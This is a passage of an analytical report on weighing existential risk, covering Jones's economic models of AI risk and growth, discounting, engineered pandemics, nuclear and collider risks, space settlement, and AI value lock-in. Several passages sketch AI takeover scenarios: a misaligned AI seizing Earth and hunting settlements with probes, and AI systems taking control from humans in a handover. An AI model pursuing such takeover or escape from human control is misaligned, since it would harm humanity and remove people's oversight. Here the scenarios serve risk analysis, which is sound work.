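Most of the calculations so far have given every future century full weight and assumed that a technology could make life ten or even a million times better. Many economists would object to both assumptions, because they give later benefits less weight than earlier ones and expect extra wealth to matter less to people who are already rich.

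In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) applies both ideas to advanced AI, which could greatly speed up economic growth but might also kill everyone. Jones considers both a risk that lasts as long as people use the AI and a one-time risk when it is introduced.

### How much better wealth can make life

The working-paper version, Jones (2023), starts from the value that Americans place on their own lives. A year of life is worth about \$250,000 to a typical American, who consumes about \$40,000 a year, so it is worth roughly six years of consumption. If being dead has a utility of zero and today's consumption is 1, the utility of a year at consumption $c$ is

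$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\bar u + \ln c$ if $\gamma = 1$. Jones chooses the constant $\bar u$ so that a year at today's consumption is worth 6. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If $\gamma$ is 1, utility is $6 + \ln c$, which economists call log utility. It rises slowly but has no upper limit. A tenfold rise in consumption brings it to 8.3, and a millionfold rise to 19.8. If $\gamma$ is 2, utility is $7 - 1/c$. Doubling consumption brings it to 6.5, and a tenfold rise to 6.9. This kind of utility is called "bounded" because even infinite consumption would bring it only to 7.

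A limit on utility also limits the value ratio, $k$. With $\gamma = 2$, getting richer can make a century at most 7/6 times as good as it is today, so the break-even one-time risk, $1 - 1/k$, is at most about 14%. With $\gamma = 3$ it is at most 8%, and with $\gamma = 1.5$, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, it is at most 25%. The tenfold and millionfold gains in the earlier examples would have to come from something other than consumption, such as more people or longer lives.

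Bostrom's $\gamma$ of 0.26 barely lowered the acceptable risk, but it came from research on health decisions. Jones's $\gamma$ describes how people value consumption, whose marginal value seems to fall much faster.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a wider range of scenarios, including some in which extinction comes long after an AI takeover. With realistic risk aversion, a planner who can't eliminate the risk of extinction may prefer not to develop the technology at all. They find that only unbounded utility can overturn this result.

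### A risk that stops when use stops

In Jones's first model, consumption grows by 10% for each year society runs the AI, and each year of use carries a risk $\delta$ of extinction. Both the growth and the risk stop when society switches the AI off. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones supposes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

$$g > \delta\,v(c), \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c},$$

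where $g$ is the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. Society should switch the AI off when $v(c)$ reaches $g/\delta$.

At a risk of 1% a year, $g/\delta$ is 10. With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth that much, which takes 40 years. The total risk of extinction over those years is 33%. At a risk of 2% a year, $g/\delta$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

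| $\gamma$ | Years of use at a risk of 1% a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

Even with log utility, the 40-year gamble improves society's prospects only modestly. It offers a 67% chance of a life worth 10 per year, so its expected value is 6.7, compared with a guaranteed 6 if society leaves the AI off.

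The model also assumes that nothing grows without AI, which favours the gamble. A post on the EA Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year once the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. In the case most like Jones's 40-year result, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. A lower discount rate shortens it further, because a growing future without AI is then worth more. With log utility and the same 1% risk, the best period is ten years at a discount rate of 2%, and at a discount rate of 1% society shouldn't start.

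In this model the yearly risk looks like a standing hazard, but the total risk is limited because people can end the hazard. That could be true of a machine with an off switch. It is less plausible for cell reprogramming, since people would still know how to build a pathogen after the laboratories closed.

### A one-time risk with faster growth

Jones's second model has a single, permanent choice. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but everyone may die at the start. The effective discount rate, $r$, is 2% a year. Half of this is the ordinary mortality rate, and the other half is people's preference for earlier benefits minus the birth rate.

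For $\gamma = 2$, the value of the future is

$$U = \frac{7}{r} - \frac{1}{r+g}.$$

This comes to 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the faster growth makes the future only about 5% better. The highest acceptable one-time risk is

$$1 - \frac{325}{341.7} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The largest acceptable risk is 1.9% with $\gamma = 3$ and 35% with $\gamma = 1.01$, which is practically log utility. With $\gamma = 1.5$ the same formula gives about 10%, so a fairly small disagreement about the value of wealth can decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable.

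Jones also considers a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite immediately. With near-log utility, society should then accept a risk of up to 93%. With $\gamma = 2$ the limit rises only from 4.9% to 7.1%, and with $\gamma = 3$ from 1.9% to 2.6%. At these higher values of $\gamma$, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to maximum utility anyway, so infinite consumption mostly gets them there sooner.

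### Longer lives

Longer lives change these results much more than faster growth does. If the AI also halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9% to 29% for $\gamma = 2$ and from 1.9% to 26.5% for $\gamma = 3$. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as "in the same units".

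A lower discount rate can raise or lower the limit. Jones reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, which gives the distant future more weight. If the AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit for $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys more value. If the AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% figure is sensitive to the starting discount rate. Halving mortality lowers the effective rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which is so close to zero that the future becomes about 11 times as valuable. If Jones had started from 0.60%, the rate would have fallen to 0.10% and the limit would be 84%. At a starting rate of 0.50%, the future with AI would have had infinite value, and any risk short of certain extinction would have been acceptable.

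This happens because Jones holds the birth rate constant. When fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster each year, and after a thousand years it is about 150 times as large as it would otherwise have been. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that the model limits the value of consumption but not the value of population. If the technology raised population growth by a full percentage point, Jones's approach would allow a risk of 52%. Giving additional people diminishing value lowers this to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the value diminishes. (These two figures are rough, because they depend on the unit in which the model measures the initial population.)

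harsimony also warns against applying such limits repeatedly, because ten risks of 30% in a row would leave only a 3% chance of survival.

Jones points out that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is much worse, and giving it more weight would lower all of these limits.

### The same model with a permanent hazard

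An article about Jones's work (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026) describes two ways AI might kill everyone. AI could help someone engineer a supervirus, or it could act like a superintelligent alien and wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice. The danger of an engineered virus could recur for as long as people have the technology, while the danger from a superintelligence might come only once.

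Jones doesn't calculate how much permanent hazard would be acceptable, but his second model needs only a small change. A hazard of $h$ per year adds to the effective discount rate of the society that uses the AI, so for $\gamma = 2$ the break-even hazard solves

$$\frac{7}{r_{\text{AI}}+h} - \frac{1}{r_{\text{AI}}+h+g_{\text{AI}}} = U_{\text{forgo}},$$

where $r_{\text{AI}}$ is the effective discount rate with the AI and $U_{\text{forgo}}$ is the value of the future without it. The permanent-hazard figures in the next table are this report's own, as is the one-time limit of 2.4%.

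| What the technology brings ($\gamma = 2$) | Effective discount rate without it | Highest one-time risk | Highest permanent hazard, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 2% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 10% growth | 0.55% | 2.4% | 0.013% |
| Infinite consumption, halved mortality | 2% | 30% | 0.65% |
| Infinite consumption, halved mortality | 0.55% | 91% | 0.52% |

In the first two rows, lower discounting halves the acceptable one-time risk but cuts the acceptable permanent hazard by almost nine-tenths. In the last two rows, a society that cares more about the future should accept three times as much one-time risk for the sake of longer lives, but slightly less permanent hazard.

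A permanent hazard directly offsets the fall in mortality. If the AI reduces the yearly death rate by 0.5 percentage points and adds 0.5 points of extinction hazard, the expected population at every future date is the same as before. Halving mortality therefore raises the tolerable hazard by exactly 0.5 points a year, whatever the discount rate.

This result depends on the constant birth rate, though Jones argues that the assumption isn't important. He considers a simpler world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the population and justifies a one-time risk of up to 50%, which is $1 - 1/k$ with $k = 2$. He is right that longer lives still justify a large one-time risk. But a doubling in value justifies a permanent hazard of only $(k-1)b$, or about 0.01% per century if all the other hazards are natural. With a constant birth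 rate, halving mortality justified 0.5% per year, over 4,000 times as much.

### Discounting as a background hazard

A constant discount rate works exactly like an extra background hazard. Discounting at 2% a year has the same effect on the comparison as a background hazard under which humanity could expect to last 50 years.

This gives a simple exchange rate between the two kinds of danger. If every year is equally good, a one-time risk $p$ leaves a share $1-p$ of the future's value, and a standing hazard $h$ leaves a share $r/(r+h)$. They do equal harm when

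$$p = \frac{h}{r+h}.$$

For cell reprogramming, the standing hazard of 0.1 per century is 0.1% a year.

| Discount rate plus background hazard, per year | One-time risk that does as much harm as a standing hazard of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 4.8% |
| 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| Natural hazards only, 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% |

Heavy discounting narrows the gap between the two models and can reverse their ranking. At any discount rate above 0.9% a year, a standing hazard of 0.1 per century does less harm than a one-time risk of 10%, because much of the standing danger falls in later decades, which discounting gives little weight, while the one-time risk threatens everything immediately. So the government that hears "10% this century" about cell reprogramming should consider the recurring danger worse only if it gives the distant future substantial weight.

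Whether it should is partly an ethical question. Ord would object that a catastrophe is no less bad for happening later. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, point out that the longtermist argument implies reducing existential risk even when this places extreme burdens on people alive today. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on that argument, so they use standard cost-benefit analysis to make their own case for more spending.

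Jones supports them on spending in a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about \$100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. A society that discounts the future heavily can therefore still have good reason to fear extinction, although it has less reason to distinguish a recurring danger from a one-time one.

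### An application to engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) studies a standing hazard much like the one from cell reprogramming. He assumes that biology will eventually allow small groups to engineer deadly viruses, and that the extra danger will then last until civilisation changes fundamentally. He asks whether stopping all science for one year would do more good than harm. A pause would postpone the danger by a year but also hold back later improvements in health and income.

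Clancy first simplifies the problem to a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of risk, $d$. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected loss is $2dU$, where $U$ is the value of one life. The benefits arrive late and go only to the grandchild, whose life becomes about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through better health. The two sides balance when

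$$d^* = \frac{0.125\% + 0.261\%}{2} \approx 0.2\% \text{ per year.}$$

The full model assumes that a year of science takes 74 years to benefit the average person in the world, and it discounts the future by 2% a year. Clancy uses this rate to represent the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict a policy's effects. It doesn't mean that future people matter less. Transformative AI accounts for about four-fifths of the rate.

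In this model, science does more good than harm if the added risk of death is below 0.13% to 0.15% a year, depending on how the model treats health. An earlier version, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, put the limit higher, at 0.2% to 0.5%. These limits leave out the possibility that a pandemic ends civilisation.

Clancy's estimate of the likely danger comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Clancy converts the tournament's forecasts about engineered pathogens into yearly risks.

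| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of human extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the later future above which a pause is better, in years of today's world | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

Both groups' estimates of the added risk of death are well below the limit. The experts' figure amounts to another Covid-19 about every three years, but the benefits of science would still outweigh that.

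Extinction changes the result because it also destroys whatever would have followed the present era. In the model with more realistic health gains, a year of science is worth only about 0.02 to 0.03 years of the world's present welfare. Dividing this by the yearly chance of extinction gives the lower figures in the last row. A pause is worthwhile if the later future is worth more than about a century of the present world on the experts' forecasts, or at least 19,000 years on the superforecasters' forecasts. A future limited only by natural hazards would be worth 870,000 years, so a longtermist might favour the pause on either set of forecasts.

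Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, for two reasons. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI were also far more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. The first reason is fairly weak, because predicting opinions differs from predicting catastrophes. But the experts' figures are uncertain too, since only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

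He also notes that a pause achieves nothing if the dangerous discoveries have already been made and only better tools are still needed. Overall, he thinks there is about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, but he declines to turn this into an expected value.

A one-year pause is a much smaller decision than giving up a technology forever. In Clancy's model the danger lasts about 50 years on average, so even the experts' extinction risk adds up to only about 1.1%. If the hazard were permanent, we would apply the earlier condition for using a technology, $k > 1 + h/b$, with any discount rate added to $b$. The table shows how much better the technology would have to make every century to meet that condition.

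| Discount rate plus background hazard, per year | Superforecasters' hazard | Experts' hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards only | 2.4 times as good | 200 times as good |
| 0.1% | 0.16% better | 23% better |
| 2% | 0.008% better | 1.1% better |

With $\gamma = 2$, no increase in consumption could make a century even 1.2 times as good, so wealth alone could never justify either hazard in the first row. At a combined rate of 2% a year, being about 7% richer would be enough to justify accepting the experts' hazard permanently.

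## Whether risk falls after a dangerous technology arrives, and whether it stays low

Nuclear weapons posed a one-time risk first and a standing hazard afterward. Before the first test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Emil Konopinski and his colleagues found convincing reasons why this could not happen. They still recommended further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

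The best-known estimate of this risk is probably worthless. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced this number. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

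The first explosion settled the question for bombs of that kind, but it could not alone settle it for the much hotter fusion bombs that followed. The danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, or 1 in 100,000 per year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, almost the same yearly rate. The median nuclear expert gave 0.55%, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. These figures rest on judgement, since nobody has observed a full-scale nuclear war or the nuclear winter that might follow it.

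At Ord's rate of about 0.1% per century, the accumulated risk from the standing hazard exceeds even Compton's inflated figure within four months. That rate is also roughly the permanent hazard that a society facing only natural dangers could accept for a tenfold gain.

### What eighty years of survival can show

Ord says in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that some 200,000 years of human survival are good evidence that the risk from natural hazards is low. But the nuclear age has lasted only 81 years, so surviving it this far is little evidence that nuclear risk is low.

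| Constant hazard, per year | Chance of surviving 81 years | Years of survival needed before the rate looks unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 2,300 |
| 0.001%, Ord's figure for nuclear war | 99.9% | 230,000 |

The last column shows how long humanity would have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving at that rate, the same threshold that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction. By this standard, survival since 1945 is evidence only against hazards above about 2.8% a year. Someone who believed that nuclear weapons added a hazard of 0.1 per century, as the laboratories do in the cell-reprogramming example, would have no reason to be surprised that humanity has survived.

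### Colliders and the limits of a safety bound

A particle collider can start a catastrophe only while it is running. In the late 1990s, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists tried to show that this danger was negligible.

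Cosmic rays have been causing collisions like RHIC's for billions of years, yet the Moon survives, and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Arnon Dar and colleagues concluded from the rate of supernovae that the chance of a quick catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million. For a slow catastrophe that destroyed the Earth over a billion years, their limit was 2 in a million. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to obtain limits between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

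Kent objected that these limits were much less reassuring than they sounded. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of 2 in 100 million means an expected 120 deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. He thought the government would clearly never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

He also found that both groups had confused the risk of a single run with the risk of running the machine for much longer. Dar and colleagues claimed that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But 500 million years contains 50 million ten-year runs, so their limit allows a cumulative risk of

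$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00000002 = 1,$$

which corresponds to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake when they described the other group's limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. A limit 100 million times higher would have allowed a catastrophe about once every five years. After Kent pointed out the problem, they removed their reassurances and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

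Kent proposed a much stricter standard. British rules for radioactive waste capped the annual risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a risk of killing everyone is about $10^{-15}$ per year. It falls to $10^{-22}$ if we also count the $10^{17}$ people who might otherwise live over the next billion years.

These limits are based on the harm a catastrophe would do and leave out the experiment's possible benefits, as Kent partly concedes. Someone who maximised expected value would accept a one-time risk of 2 in 100 million if the resulting physics improved the whole future by more than that proportion. This gain is small, but a physicist would still have to argue that the experiment was likely to produce it. The official case for RHIC relied instead on the claim that the risk was negligible.

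Kent stresses that the calculations gave upper limits on the risk, and that the true risk is zero if the accepted physics is right. Because the risk may be zero, each safe run is evidence that the collider is harmless. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a collider is deadly, and that each run of a deadly collider has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. The first run carries a risk of 0.5%. After five safe runs, the collider is very likely harmless, and the next run carries a risk of only 0.016%. However many times physicists run the machine, the total risk never exceeds 1%.

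Nuclear war is different because it depends on what people do in each crisis. Even if leaders avoid war in one crisis, different leaders may start one in the next, so the risk keeps accumulating unless something about the world changes. A danger is a standing hazard if each exposure gives people a new chance to make a fatal mistake. If it instead depends on an unknown fact that one trial would reveal, it is close to a one-time risk, even when people repeat the trial.

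### Pathogens and the spread of skills

The danger from engineered pathogens is a standing hazard, and it may grow, because each new group that learns to make a pathogen adds another chance of an accident or an attack. The record so far is even less informative than the nuclear one, because twenty safe years would count only against hazards above about 12% a year.

A technology can go decades without causing a catastrophe even as the hazard rises. Suppose 1,000 people are able to build a pathogen that could kill everyone, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing it, making the total hazard 0.01% a year. If the number of capable people doubles every decade, humanity has a 96% chance of surviving the first fifty years but, if it does, only a 24% chance of surviving the next fifty. By the end of the hundred years, about a million people have the skill and the hazard is 10%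 a year.

Better defences could change this. If every decade they halved each person's chance of causing a catastrophe, the hazard would stay at 0.01% a year, which is still fatal eventually. If they cut that chance to a third every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 0.25%. So the hazard falls if vaccines, monitoring and controls on materials improve faster than the skills spread, and neither trend is certain. Experts disagree widely about the result. In the forecasts that Clancy used, the biosecurity experts put the yearly extinction risk over 100 times as high as the superforecasters did.

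People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad reasons that future technologies will probably be much more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who believe in a time of perils, and so expect the danger to pass, must explain why humanity will soon learn to control these technologies. Besides growing wealth, discussed earlier, the main proposed explanations are settling space, becoming more prudent and building advanced AI.

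### How much safety comes from settling space

Sagan wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". An asteroid can destroy one planet, but separate asteroids are very unlikely to destroy several planets at about the same time. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended this view at length. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he warns that sceptical arguments might delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

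Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of being lost to a local disaster, and survivors always replace lost settlements before the next century. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all $m$ settlements in one century is $0.1^m$. Three settlements reduce the risk from 10% to 0.1%, and ten reduce it to 1 in 10 billion.

If lost settlements aren't replaced, the expected time until all ten are gone is only about 29 centuries, compared with ten centuries for a single settlement. A backup planet that can't rebuild the others therefore gives humanity some extra time but no lasting safety.

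Thorstad accepts that space settlement would protect against natural disasters but points out that this would barely reduce total risk. Ord puts natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century and total risk at one in six, so removing every natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. Thorstad doubts that distance would protect anyone from the larger dangers. People who could design a pathogen to kill everyone on Earth could probably send it to Mars, and a few Martian colonists would be unlikely to stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around other stars would be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away.

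Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, that some settlements would deliberately cut themselves off. Some groups might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, and others to preserve humanity. Distance would make war between planets difficult and often pointless. A misaligned AI that spread by transmitting information would also need someone to receive it. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

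This reply depends on whether the settlements' chances of escape are independent. If each of ten settlements has its own 20% chance of escaping a catastrophe that spreads, there is an 89% chance that at least one escapes. But the 20% may instead be the chance that the AI lacks the means or the motive to hunt them down, in which case the settlements will probably all escape or all be destroyed, and the chance that any survives is close to 20%. A commenter on Rendall's post makes a version of this objection, saying that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could also send killer probes, and that a present-day spacecraft reaches Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks a conqueror would need strange motives to send them, and that the defenders would see the attack coming.

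The philosopher Émile Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney argue that expansion into space would create new dangers, including wars between settlements. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) extends this argument to conceivable disasters that could spread through a whole galaxy. Self-replicating machines might destroy every civilisation they encountered. "Vacuum decay", a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space, would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. If any one settlement could start such a disaster, every new settlement would increase the danger to all the others.

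The table compares these views. The second column includes only independent local disasters. The third adds a shared risk of 1% per century that more settlements cannot reduce. The last instead assumes that each settlement has a 0.1% chance per century of destroying all of them.

| Settlements | Local disasters only | With a shared risk of 1% | With a 0.1% risk from each settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
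| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1.0% | 63% |

On the assumptions in the last column, three settlements are safest, and a hundred are almost as dangerous as one. A civilisation with 100 million settled star systems could keep its total risk per century below 1 in 10,000 only if the average system's chance of starting a galactic disaster in that time were below 1 in a trillion.

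JordanStone's conclusion that such a disaster is practically inevitable over long periods holds only if at least one of these threats is physically possible and no defence can stop it. He gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible and strange matter a 20% chance, and calls these figures best guesses. If vacuum decay is impossible, a billion settlements are no more likely to cause it than one. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that only a deep error in present physics would leave a large spacefaring civilisation vulnerable to extinction, so expansion carries only a small risk of disaster. Self-replicating machines may be an exception because they require no new physics. The risk from them depends on whether a settlement can defend itself.

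Another commenter on the same post suggests that extinction risk could fall permanently to zero once probes are travelling away from each other at nearly the speed of light. A disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch the probes if speed were their only protection. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, so sufficiently distant regions will lose all contact with each other, and a disaster in one could never reach the rest. This could save some of humanity's descendants, but it wouldn't reduce the dangers that each region creates for itself.

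A commenter on an online version of Thorstad's argument makes the simpler point that killing $10^{20}$ people should be much harder than killing $10^{10}$. This is true of dangers that kill people separately or in one place, but not of a threat that copies itself, because a larger population provides more material for making copies and contains more people who might release the threat.

### Whether prudence can grow and last

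Thorstad objects to the appeal to wisdom mainly because Sagan and Ord give few details. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may develop virtues such as patience, unity and self-discipline. Thorstad asks how much two of these would help.

If countries became more unified, they would care about harm to all of humanity instead of only their own citizens. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so for them the stakes of a global catastrophe would rise less than sevenfold. Even for a country with 5% of the world's population, the stakes would rise only twentyfold. Thorstad thinks this is far less than a lasting period of safety would require. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can also make governments somewhat more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

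The best reply is that several modest improvements can multiply. If unity, patience and better forecasting each cut the risk by a factor of twenty, together they would cut it by a factor of 8,000, from one in six per century to about 1 in 48,000. Thorstad allows that a combination of virtues might be enough, but says nobody has made the case in detail. That criticism is still fair, because greater concern about a danger doesn't reduce it by the same factor. For example, a government could care twenty times as much about engineered pathogens and still have no way to find a secret laboratory.

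Prudence would also have to last. Suppose the hazard is zero while society is careful and 0.1 per century when it is careless. If society is careful 90% of the time, the average hazard is 0.01 per century, and humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries. To keep the average as low as the upper estimate of natural risk, society could be careless in only about one year in every 870. Habits and laws have rarely been that reliable. A prudent generation could do more for later ones by dismantling weapons or building defences that keep working after people stop paying attention.

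Even a protective technology can become a new danger if later generations misuse it. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection, since a society that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, through a mining accident or in a war. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The power to move such asteroids would do more harm than good if it added an annual risk of more than 1 in 100 million.

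### Stability through advanced AI

A civilisation run by advanced AI might not have these lapses. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of *High risk, low reward*, saying it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. This is a large omission, because many people who believe in a time of perils expect AI to end it.

The most detailed case for such stability is *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work humans can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly. Institutions built on such systems could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

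Human institutions change partly because members die and their successors want different things. Software doesn't have to age, and an institution could store many exact copies of it, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the errors are independent, most of a set of three copies will be corrupted at about 0.03% of checks. With five copies, this happens about once in 100,000 checks, and with eleven, about once in two billion. The institution could make this failure rate as low as it liked by adding copies.

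As with settlements in space, independence is crucial. If every copy has the same flaw in its values, comparing them won't reveal it, and error correction will preserve it along with everything else people put in at the start.

A stable society is not necessarily a safe one. A system that reliably maintained a cruel government would protect humanity from extinction but destroy most of the future's value, which could be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here. Advanced AI would replace some standing hazards with a one-time risk that people lock in the wrong values. A society could reduce that risk by letting its institutions change their goals after careful reflection, but this would also make it possible for those goals to drift or for someone to take control of the institutions.

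The power required is another difficulty. JordanStone thinks a government able to prevent galactic disasters would have to observe every dangerous activity and be impossible to overthrow, which he admits sounds authoritarian. A less powerful institution might be enough for one planet, where it would only need to watch the few facilities and materials that could cause an existential catastrophe. But as more people become able to build a dangerous pathogen with ordinary equipment, it would have to come closer to watching everyone.

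### One handover of power or a new risk with each AI system

Whether AI makes the future safer also depends on how its own danger is spread over time. The danger may lie mainly in a single handover of power, when AI systems become capable enough to take control from humans. If those systems have good aims, they could help design their successors and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The same abilities that made them dangerous would make them very effective at this, so the risk would be close to one-time.

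The other possibility is that every new system brings its own danger, because success with one may not carry over to a more capable successor or to another developer's system. JordanStone believes that creating a superintelligence may always carry an existential risk, even after somebody has worked out how to align one, because destruction tends to be easier than defence. A hostile system with no interest in its own survival could use weapons that would also destroy it.

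Rendall, in his replies to comments on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, is cautious about assuming that attackers have the advantage. He says that most scholars who find the idea of an offence–defence balance useful think it tends to favour defence in wars on Earth. That tendency may not carry over to AI, but it makes an attacker's advantage less obvious. Even if attackers had the advantage, a well-aligned AI that arrived first could prevent a rival from being built if it had effective control over the necessary computing power and expertise. Such control may be easier while advanced AI depends on large data centres than after ordinary computers can run it.

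If new systems do keep adding risk, the important question is how much of what developers learn from one system applies to the next. Gan's model assumes that safety research protects all later systems. The table shows how much such learning could matter if the first system carries a 10% risk. In the second column, developers learn nothing; in the third, the $n$th system's risk is $10\%/n$; and in the last, the risk halves with each new system.

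| Systems built | Chance of survival with no learning | With slow learning | With fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 47% | 81% |

With fast learning, the whole series of systems is equivalent to a one-time risk of about 19%. With slow learning, the risk from each new system also keeps falling, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain. The two patterns look rather similar after ten systems.

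Present evidence doesn't settle which description fits AI. The case for a single handover depends on a future system being powerful enough to prevent rivals and trustworthy enough to be given that power. The case for a recurring danger depends on nobody ever gaining such control, or on alignment having to be solved again at each level of ability. The danger could also recur through several generations of systems and then end with a handover. In that case, the number of generations would matter as much as the risk of the handover itself.

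### Telling a falling hazard from a constant one

Humanity would have to survive for a very long time before its survival alone could show whether the risk had fallen. Suppose the hazard from nuclear weapons has either been a constant 0.1% a year since 1945, or started at 0.1% a year and halved every fifty years. Humanity had a 92% chance of surviving until now under the constant hazard and a 95% chance under the falling one, so its survival favours the falling hazard by only 1.03 to 1. The ratio would be about 1.5 to 1 after 500 years of survival and about 7 to 1 after 2,000 years.

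Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. If a country recorded eight serious false alarms in forty years and four in the next forty, a drop that large would have about a one-in-five chance of occurring even if the underlying rate had not changed. For a drop from forty false alarms to twenty, the chance would be less than 1%. Governments would have to record these events consistently, though, because secrecy can make the number appear to fall and better detection can make it appear to rise.

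The most useful observations for judging whether risk is falling depend on the technology. For nuclear weapons, they include how many states have them, how long leaders have to decide whether to launch, and whether arms-control agreements survive changes of government. For pathogens, the important comparison is between how quickly the skills and equipment needed to cause an outbreak spread and how quickly societies can detect and stop one. If the number of people able to start a pandemic doubles while the time it takes to make a vaccine stays the same, the hazard is probably rising even if nobody has attacked.

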